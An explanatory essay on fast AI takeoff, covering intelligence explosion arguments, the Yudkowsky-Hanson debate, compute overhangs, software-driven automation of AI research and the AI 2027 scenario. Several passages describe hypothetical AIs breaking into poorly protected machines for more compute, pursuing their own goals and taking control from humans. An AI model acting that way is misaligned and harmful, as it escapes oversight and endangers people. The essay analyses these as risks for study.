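# Fast AI takeoff by a small group: sudden capability jumps, large chip clusters and the limits of oversight

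## What a fast takeoff is and what the scenario assumes

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Guesses at how long this would take run from decades down to days, and a fast takeoff is one that lasts months or less. The worry is that if AI improved enormously within a few months on one small group's computers, governments, rival companies and even the group's own supervisors might have little chance to react. The idea is about sixty years old, but it has become a practical question because AI companies now use their systems to help build the next ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI writes most of the code inside those companies.

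### Good's argument and its missing step

The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called this machine "the last invention that man need ever make", and thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth).

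Good's argument covers a single step, in which one machine designs a better one, but an explosion takes many steps. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, names the premise that Good left implicit, that the process can repeat, so the first AI creates a second, the second a third, and so on. Good came close to saying this when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing argument in *The Singularity*. He reasons that a machine that beats humans at designing machines can design something more intelligent than anything humans can design. Humans designed this machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. The chain holds only if each machine does what it is capable of, and Chalmers allows for "defeaters" that would stop it,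 such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

Even endless repetition doesn't guarantee an explosion, though. Suppose the first successor is 10 percent better than its designer, the next 5 percent better, the next 2.5 percent, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the original designer. The philosopher David Thorstad raises a similar objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that AI might approach human intelligence, but objects that an explosion would require rapid growth to continue across many orders of magnitude. His cautionary example is world population, which grew so sharply for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

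Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better successors, which then build better ones in turn. An intelligence explosion happens if this loop speeds AI up so much that years of progress fit into months or less. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion if the gains shrink or each round takes too long.

### How long it lasts, and whether it jumps

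People often argue about the length of takeoff when they mean its shape. A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance far above the earlier trend, and its size is the number of years the trend would have needed to reach the same point. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research center, treats continuity as a measure of how surprising progress is. On a continuous path, someone who extrapolates from existing systems predicts the next ones roughly correctly, however soon or late they arrive.

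If "far beyond human level" means a thousandfold gain on some measure of capability, ten doublings are enough, since they multiply the starting figure by 1,024. If capability doubles every five weeks, the whole gain takes 50 weeks, though each week's system is only about 15 percent better than the last and no week stands out. Growth can also start more slowly. If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, the system is only eight times better after seven months. The remaining 128-fold gain takes another four and a half months, and the tenth doubling takes a week.

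Another field might improve eightfold in one day but otherwise double once a year. That day equals three years of progress at the usual rate, which is clearly a jump, but the rest of the climb takes seven years.

| Hypothetical path | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every five weeks | 6× | 37× | 220× | 50 weeks |
| Doubles in three months, then faster each time | 2× | 5× | 29× | just over 11 months |
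| Leaps eightfold on day one, then doubles yearly | 10× | 11× | 13× | 7 years |

At three months the path with the jump is ahead, and an observer might well worry about the wrong one. How fast progress looks also depends on how often the observer can check. If a company's systems double in capability every five weeks but it shows the public a new model once a quarter, outsiders see a series of sixfold steps while its own staff see a smooth curve.

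As Thorstad describes it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has a model of this general kind in which intelligence grows continuously, doubling in 7.5 months, reaching a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and approaching infinity at 18. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such curves to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimeter away but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

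The terms for takeoff speed are confusing because writers use them differently. Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it takes months or years. Other writers use "slow" to mean smooth, however little time the takeoff takes. A 2024 post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, objects to that usage and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* catalogues the competing meanings. It began after people who were asked what they meant by fast or slow takeoff gave answers quite unlike the ones expected.

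There is no agreed measure of intelligence, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved in roughly a straight line on Elo, the usual rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, and over the same years the odds of a program beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. A "thousandfold" jump therefore means little unless we know what was measured. Counting a jump in years of earlier progress partly avoids this problem, but it still requires judging how the earlier trend would have continued.

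### What AI can do and what it does to the world

A capability takeoff is growth in what AI systems can do, and an impact takeoff is growth in their effects. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains one measure of a capability takeoff, which starts with AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and ends with AI that can do all of them. Impact can lag behind capability. A system that can do an accountant's work doesn't change accountancy until firms buy it, reorganize the office around it and satisfy their regulators, and new technologies have typically taken decades to show up in growth figures. Work that depends on factories or clinical trials has further reasons to lag.

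The lag is probably shortest in AI research, which happens mostly on computers, inside companies that can use their own software the day it works. Those companies may also keep a new system to themselves, a practice called internal deployment, and capability can then climb for months with no effect outside the company. The effects might arrive all at once when the company releases a much stronger system. They could also arrive without any release, if the system, or whoever controlled it, used its capabilities to take power by force. So a government that watched only productivity or employment figures could miss most of a fast takeoff.

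### What the chips do

Much of the scenario depends on who holds the chips, because AI models are both trained and run on them. A model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and training sets those numbers. Computers run the model over huge amounts of text and other data, compare its output with the target, and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the error. In later stages, they also reward the model for completing tasks. Inference is running the finished model, which produces text in small chunks called tokens while its weights stay fixed. Training and inference use the same sort of arithmetic, so a cluster of chips can do either. "Compute" usually refers to both the hardware and the number of calculations it performs.

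Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets out of a given amount of compute. A better training method produces an equally capable model with fewer calculations, or a more capable one with the same number. A better way of running a model gets more work out of the chips a developer already has, without a new training run. Both kinds of advance are software, so developers can make them without waiting for new chips to be manufactured.

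Training a model takes far more chips than running one copy. *Train once, deploy many*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, gives tens of thousands of chips for training and a few dozen for each running copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also gives a few dozen per copy. A developer who trains on 30,000 chips and needs 30 per copy can therefore run 1,000 copies on the same chips as soon as training ends.

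That understates the labor available, because one copy can serve many requests at once. In October 2025 Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that labor in human terms. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for inference, enough by Epoch's median estimate for 19 trillion tokens a day. The number of workers this represents depends on how many tokens make up one person's working day, which is hard to decide. Human thinking speed suggests 240,000, which would give 80 million workers. Comparing the tokens that the model GPT-5 used on software tasks with the time people need for them suggests between 800,000 and 8 million, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods and got 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate is very uncertain and covers only tasks the models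 can already do, but even the low end of the interval is about forty times the number of people employed at the leading AI companies, which Epoch puts on the order of 10,000.

Extra chips can also be used to train a better model, and the gains from better training and more running copies multiply. Epoch AI assumes that twice as many running copies produce twice the output, and that a developer can cut training compute by some factor *x* without losing output by raising inference compute by *x* to the power *c*. Together these assumptions imply that output is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*, where *I* is inference compute and *T* is training compute. Epoch earlier estimated that *c* is near 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If *c* is 1, a developer with twice the chips who doubles both training and inference compute gets four times the output. This is a reason to expect the developer with the largest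 cluster to have an advantage. The argument has limits, because the trade between training and inference typically works over only a few orders of magnitude, and twice as many researchers seldom make twice as many discoveries.

Companies divide their chips between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that the trade-off should push them toward a roughly equal split, and it estimates that about 44 percent of OpenAI's compute went to inference in 2025. The number of copies also depends on how much inference each one needs. If the first human-level system needs a hundred times as much inference per task, the same chips can do a hundredth as many tasks, so Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, expects heavy inference use to soften the impact of the first such systems.

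### Four assumptions, three positions

Good's argument did not specify who would own the AI. The scenario in which a small group owns it and pulls far ahead rests on four assumptions that can fail separately.

One assumption is that a fast takeoff needs few people. That could be true because a single insight accounts for most of the gain in capability, or because AI has taken over the jobs of the thousands of staff that a leading company now employs. It would be false if progress still depended on know-how spread across many teams, suppliers and published papers.

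The group must also control the chips. A data center costs far more than a clever idea, and running one involves landlords, power companies and paying customers. Researchers at a large company may understand its best model better than anyone and still have no say over what the company runs on its machines.

Capability also has to rise very fast, with short rounds of improvement and gains that don't shrink from one round to the next. If it rose more slowly, a small group could still end up controlling AI, but over the course of a decade, and there would be elections, lawsuits and rival products during that time.

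Finally, the scenario assumes outsiders notice or act too late. Outsiders here include rivals, governments, and the company's own directors and safety staff, who may work in the same building without knowing what the group is doing. Even if they notice in time, someone must have the authority to intervene. If every check fails, the group might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to override all rivals.

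These assumptions are not independent. For instance, a faster rise makes a late response more likely. Still, the scenario needs all four. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would hold about a quarter of the time. The world isn't necessarily safe if one of them fails. For example, capability could rise very fast in a dozen companies at once, with no small group in charge.

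Researchers disagree about which of the four to believe. Some, including the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, expect a sudden breakthrough. *MIRI Conversations* summarizes his view as something like a phase transition around human-level AI. Others think the more likely danger is a software intelligence explosion inside one company, where automated researchers keep improving algorithms, data and code on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues are most concerned about this possibility. Gradualists such as the AI researcher Paul Christiano expect continuous, possibly fast, change that many actors share in and can see coming. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

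## The case for a sudden breakthrough by a small team

In the most sudden version of takeoff, one project finds something its rivals lack and within months, or possibly days, pulls too far ahead for them to catch up. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a scenario in which an AI project at a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government builds a system that can improve itself, and the improvements don't level off. The cause might be a basic insight, or someone with money might run a scalable algorithm on an unprecedented amount of computing power. The AI rewrites its own code and rents or steals more machines, so it never has to wait for a new chip factory. Eventually it can design molecular machinery, and from then on the future depends mainly on the AI's goals.

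The takeoff is fast because improvements compound. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in one year with one that returns 1.001-fold in one hour. The second grows far more over a year, because reinvesting the proceeds every hour would yield more than 6,000 times the original stake. A self-improving AI has the same reason to favor quick software changes over slow hardware changes.

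Yudkowsky's example of a problem that such an AI would solve as it became more capable was predicting the structure of proteins. By 2021 a specialized program, AlphaFold 2, did this well enough to start replacing other methods, without any takeoff. He meant it only as an example, but a task that seems to require a superintelligence may turn out not to need one.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the warning to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. This claim is mainly about control and would still apply if the superintelligence took ten years to arrive, so a reader can accept it and still doubt that takeoff will be sudden.

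### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a sudden takeoff is that evolution has already produced something like one. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two lines separated a few million years ago. Yet humans can build nuclear power plants, and chimpanzees can't build even a tenth of one. Evolution shaped our ancestors' brains for chipping flint and outwitting each other, but the same brains could also do physics. In a 2021 online exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky concluded that a small addition to a chimp-like design can produce many new abilities at once.

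Yudkowsky also finds no sign in the fossil record that intelligence became rapidly harder to increase. Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*. It made this progress through random mutation and natural selection, without getting any better at designing brains as the brains improved. An AI that worked on its own design would get better at it, so he reasons that "researchers getting smarter at optimizing themselves ought to go FOOM", his word for an intelligence explosion.

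In *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post from December 2008, Yudkowsky uses two equations to compare outside improvement with self-improvement. If a constant outside force improves a system, its ability *y* grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the system's own ability drives the improvement, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and ability starting from 1 grows exponentially, *y* = *e*^(*mt*). He expects such a loop either to slow to a stop or to explode, because progress at a pace humans could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

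As a reader objected under the post, *m* can take any value in the equation. The same equation describes something that grows 2 percent a year and doubles in 35 years, and something that grows 2 percent an hour and doubles in 35 hours. The case for an explosion therefore needs a separate reason to think *m* is large.

The comparison with apes is also weak evidence for a threshold. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that it only "lightly suggests" one. The few million years since humans and apes diverged left time for many separate adaptations. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports the economist's view that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, without any clear difference in its architecture.

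Christiano replies, in a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, that evolution wasn't selecting for general technical ability. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at science or at passing on knowledge. Simple changes that would have greatly improved those skills could therefore go unused for millions of years, until circumstances changed and selection favored them. But AI companies want useful systems from the start, and they have every incentive to take easy gains as soon as they appear.

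The reply depends on two assumptions. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives roughly a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made chimps or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30 percent chance that people continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AIs. Researchers have overlooked powerful ideas before. They dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early version in their book *Perceptrons*.

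Culture may also become useful abruptly, regardless of what evolution is selecting for. If animals copy a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill is lost, on average, at the tenth attempt to copy it. At 95 percent, it lasts until the twentieth, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long the group keeps a skill.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* raises a different objection. Under evolution, each brain starts nearly from scratch, learns for a lifetime and then dies, and what it learned is lost. Once culture let each generation build on the last, a leap in human abilities was bound to follow. Developers don't train AI this way, so they won't see the same leap.

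Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in 2021 that a difference between evolution and engineering is no reason to expect smooth AI progress, which is fair. Human evolution shows that a small change to a mind can have enormous effects, but it gives much less reason to think that engineers who constantly test their systems would be unprepared for such a change.

### The uranium pile

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor as a model of how gradual changes can produce an abrupt result. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built it in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. Whether this chain reaction grows or dies out depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. If *k* is 0.9994, a single neutron starts a chain that dies out after about 1,700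 neutrons in all, but if *k* is 1.0006, the chain keeps growing for as long as the conditions last.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky describes how Fermi calculated that the pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers. On December 2, Fermi had the last control rod drawn out a little at a time. Each time, the radiation rose and leveled off, until *k* reached 1.0006 and the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes. Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes, or 14 doublings, which amounts to a 16,000-fold increase.

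The radiation in Fermi's pile doubled at a comfortable interval of two minutes because the pile needed the small fraction of neutrons, about 0.6 percent, that emerge with a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. The counterpart in AI is the generation time, which is how long one full round of the self-improvement loop takes. An AI could be past the threshold and still improve slowly if each round required months of training.

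Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. Fermi's uranium pile proves that a system can behave quite differently with 57 layers than with 56, but not that AI has such a threshold. Fermi also knew which number to watch and how to calculate it, and nobody can do that for AI.

### The debate with Hanson

A threshold would explain a jump, but not why a small group would make it. Yudkowsky's explanation is insight, by which he means knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. A team that understood something basic about intelligence could gain a sudden advantage over teams that didn't.

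Hanson disagreed, and in late 2008 the two debated this in a series of blog posts, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson begins with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to develop a set of tools that help improve one another, and to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this could work. He points out that tools have always helped people make better tools, but bursts of mutual improvement have noticeably changed the growth of the world economy only about three times in history.

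Hanson's real-life example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart assembled a skilled team to do this, and in 1968 it showed a San Francisco audience the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. If any small group could get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, this team was surely a promising candidate. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

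Hanson then lists conditions that affect how far ahead one competitor could finish. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if early wins make later ones easier, and it shrinks if information leaks or firms need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepts the list and adds recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped his team somewhat but couldn't make the engineers more intelligent, whereas an AI's improvements would go into the AI itself.

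Yudkowsky found it harder to dismiss the possibility that discoveries would leak between projects. In 2013 he observed that China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3, largely because China could import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees never caught up with humans in this way, because human genes didn't spread to them. So it matters a lot whether one AI project can use another's discoveries. Yudkowsky expected that AI designs would differ too much for projects to trade discoveries easily, and that a seven-day lead might be enough if the final stage of progress was fast enough. He conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing, which moved him toward Hanson's view.

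Some of Hanson's forecasts have held up poorly. He had hopes for Cyc, a project to write out common knowledge by hand for a computer to use, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Yudkowsky was obviously right to dismiss it. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also counted it in Yudkowsky's favor that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch.

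So far, though, Hanson has the better record on the size of insights. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a hundred little things rather than a few big ones. Yudkowsky's side can reply that both models rest on one fairly simple design, the transformer, and that much of the gain came from extra compute. But a simple idea isn't much help to a small team if it takes years of engineering and huge clusters to produce large gains. In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, Hanson (2023) adds that the scenario needs a very uneven advance, a technology that improves abilities broadly, and a long-kept secret, each of which is rare.

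### A different kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks today's large language models improve through huge amounts of compute and engineering, but he doesn't expect these models to lead to superintelligence. In 2025 he described a scenario in which someone discovers a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one the human brain uses, and progress no longer requires so much compute and engineering.

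Byrnes begins with the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he regards as a single learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. The algorithm has to be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit into the human genome. Yet the same brain design, without modification, took humans from the savannah to farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, and Byrnes takes this as proof that there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm still to find.

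Language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing, so they become useful well before they can outdo the people they imitate. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to work things out for itself instead. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes very little more.

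So he expects nearly all the difficulty to come before the AI impresses anyone. He estimates that getting from there to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, a forecast built around language models. He gives at most two years for the move from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent. It might even happen during a single training run, in which case both milestones could fall in the same week. The resulting AI could surpass the world's experts in an unfamiliar subject after studying it for a day, though it wouldn't know everything.

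Byrnes's hardware estimate makes this a small-team scenario. He guesses that one consumer gaming card could train a human-level AI and run it at human speed, though he expects that researchers would use about ten of Nvidia's H100s and finish training in a couple of weeks. That training run would take a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it, and a government that watched only the giant data centers would miss most of them.

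Byrnes's argument, unlike Yudkowsky's, doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. He thinks an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be good enough at everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of a takeoff that was nearly over.

His hardware figure is a guess based on his views about what the brain computes, and he puts the discovery somewhere between 5 and 25 years away. To explain why nobody has found the algorithm yet, he compares it to a mathematical proof, which can take a lot of work to discover and still look simple in hindsight. He expected language models to remain tools like search engines and never become autonomous researchers. The amount of coding AI now does at the leading companies is some evidence against that, but it doesn't settle whether language models can reach superintelligence, and a better algorithm could exist either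 way.

### Why a late discovery would be more explosive

An overhang is unused potential that a new method could exploit at once. The usual example is chips. If a human-level AI needed only one gaming card, an inventor with a thousand cards could run a thousand copies. OpenAI had 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference in late 2025, which could run at least 480,000 copies, since an H100 is much more powerful than a gaming card. The stock of chips keeps growing, so the same discovery produces a bigger jump if it comes later.

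*Hard Takeoff* describes a hypothetical AI that is improving slowly on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make its planned changes. It then gains 10,000 times as much computing power by renting it or breaking into poorly protected machines. Even if this makes the AI only ten times faster, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement also runs on the larger system. Human ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while Yudkowsky imagines an AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

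He sees a second overhang in chip speed. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 already ran two billion steps a second. Anyone who learned how to turn those steps into good thinking could build a very fast mind on ordinary hardware.

More chips can make AI progress either smoother or more sudden. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* distinguishes between chips that substitute for insight and chips that multiply its effect. If a developer can make up for a missing idea with more hardware, a steadily growing stock of chips smooths progress. If an idea is worth more the more hardware it can use, an idea found later causes a larger jump. The post leans toward the second description for current AI, but with a lot of uncertainty.

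*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs OpenAI's strategy from Altman's statements. He thought that reaching human-level AI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff, because there would be less compute overhang. By the same logic, a ban on large training runs could be dangerous if factories kept making chips during the ban. A reader replied that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology.

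A further difficulty for a small team is that other people own the chips and most are already in use. The team would have to outbid paying customers or break into the computer systems. A large stock of chips also lets everyone else run an inefficient version of the new algorithm before anyone has developed an efficient one.

### Would a cruder version come first?

Readers' main objection to Byrnes applies a general argument from Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), that before anyone builds a powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version. One critic expects the new algorithm to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain at first. Somebody would get it working on a very large cluster, where it could automate big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Developers could also combine early versions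 with language models, which would make the change even more gradual.

Byrnes replied that the weaker version would exist, but that hardly anyone would notice. Language models can already do so much that a new kind of AI would attract little attention or money until it did something they couldn't, and by then its developers would be nearly finished. He also doubted that imitation would help. A bright student who hears a baffling remark asks what it means, and a reflex to repeat the remark would only get in the way of learning. He couldn't think of a bottleneck that would allow impressive results but still hold off superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work. The critic proposed efficiency as the bottleneck, since a thousandfold improvement takes time.

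Both sides cite Go. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero climbed from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best, which fits Byrnes's picture well. The critic answers that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one took between 30 and 300 times as much compute. He expects slower returns for future AIs near the level of top humans, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same climb would take roughly 40,000 times as much compute.

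Another reader argued that evolution can only make small changes that are each useful, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that are useful separately. But engineers may not rediscover the parts in that order. A further reply pointed out that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece can easily have nothing that works until the last piece is in.

Testing could expose a secret project as well as slow it down. One skeptic thought that finding out whether ideas work would take so many resources from the start that nobody could do it covertly. Byrnes again replies that training would take little compute. If a full run takes ten chips and two weeks, a small laboratory can try many ideas that fail. This may hold for tests in software, but an AI would still have to deal with the outside world to learn new chemistry or run a factory.

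Much of this argument depends on Byrnes's claim that human-level AI could run on a single gaming card. If he is right, an algorithm a thousand times less efficient would need about a thousand cards, which many companies could rent without drawing attention. His critics say such a crude version would appear in full view, but they are right only if human-level AI needs far more computation than he thinks.

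## The case for runaway software progress inside one AI company

Byrnes's scenario depends on an algorithm that nobody has found, but a software intelligence explosion only requires AI companies to keep using AI to build better AI until people are no longer needed for the work. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that this could happen in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Chan and colleagues argued the same in September 2026. Their 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The second paper shows that people who run leading AI companies now take the idea seriously, but it isn't an independent check on the first, because Eth and Davidson also co-wrote it.

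### How the loop works

A company's researchers improve its software, meaning its training methods, data, code and the tools around its models. As AI systems take over more of this work, the company in effect gains researchers. These systems help produce better ones, which may need less computing power, so the company can run more of them on the same chips, or may be more capable, so each does better work. Either way, the company's research capacity grows again without more chips.

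Forethought illustrates this with a toy model. Suppose a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling is harder, because the easy ideas are gone. If it takes three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half with each doubling, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. That is impossible, so something would have to slow the process before then.

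But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows down even though the workforce is still growing. The pace stays constant if each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, and the returns to research effort, *r*, measure whether real research is above or below that threshold.

Forethought's argument assumes only ordinary improvements, not breakthroughs. It roughly estimates that human researchers have been doubling the efficiency of AI software about every six months, and guesses that full automation might initially cut this to a month or two. Progress would have to stop at some physical limit on what a fixed stock of chips can do, but Forethought sees no reason for that limit to be just above human ability, since humans are presumably only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science,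 not the most intelligent possible.

A feedback loop that ran through hardware would be much slower, because companies would have to mass-produce each better chip and build data centers for it, which takes years. Chip design has had a feedback loop for decades, since better chips run better design software, but people still did much of the work, so better software sped up only part of it. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be different because AI would take over a growing share of the tasks, so each advance would speed up more of the process that produces the next one.

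They also expect AI research to be automated earlier than most other work, because it often has a clear measure of success. AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else's, and the first to automate it would gain a large advantage over its competitors.

### Turning chips into researchers

This path to a fast takeoff, unlike Byrnes's, needs a very large cluster, because the number of chips determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Chan and colleagues estimate how many that would be, using the same method that Epoch AI had used to arrive at 7 million workers. OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily tokens by the tokens per researcher gives 20 million researchers.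 With a tenfold margin of error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ only thousands.

The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems. Forethought warns that the first such AI might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one. Ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, about as many as the companies already have. Running costs would fall as software improved, but a thousandfold reduction takes ten doublings of efficiency. That would take five years if efficiency doubled every six months, or ten months if it doubled every month.

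Half a million tokens is also just what a model produced in a day-long run, and matching a person's day of work may take more. In March 2025 Forethought reported that the best AI systems could beat experts on some research tasks when both had two hours, but that people did better with more time. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's AI workforce another way, by dividing the company's computing power by a guess at the human brain's, and got about 100,000 workers. That is far more researchers than any AI company employs, but it is below Chan and colleagues' range.

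A company with 20 million researchers would also have to find useful work for them all. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Chan and colleagues suggest considering the reverse case, arguing that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers. That's plausible, but it's weak evidence about what the twenty-millionth researcher would add.

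But the workforce would grow. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply it by 100 within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They base this on the price of running a model at a given level of ability, which has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a hundredfold fall takes between eight months and just over two years, or somewhat longer if gains from better hardware are excluded.

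### The *AI 2027* scenario

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described this path in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that hundreds of millions of copies might then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The best-known version is now the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had also worked at OpenAI.

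The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on AI that can do AI research. Each system helps build the next, and the authors estimate how much faster OpenBrain's algorithms improve than they would without AI's help.

| Date in the scenario | System | Role in research | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Writes code well under careful management | 1.5× |
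| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the best human research engineers | 3× |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than anyone, in 200,000 copies | 4× |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of the research, in 250,000 copies | 10× |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Beats every human researcher, in 300,000 copies | 50× |

By June most of OpenBrain's staff can't contribute anything useful. The best researchers still have good ideas, but the AIs often reply that they tested the same idea three weeks ago and it didn't work. OpenBrain needs only 6 percent of its computing power to run the 250,000 copies. By December it has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

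Outsiders learn about this late. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, and only its leaders, the immediate team, a few dozen American officials and a number of Chinese spies know what it can do. China steals the model in February 2027, which makes the race closer. Agent-4 is then found to have its own goals, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, they continue at full speed and gradually lose control of the economy to the AIs, which kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down for a few months and build an AI that does what they want.

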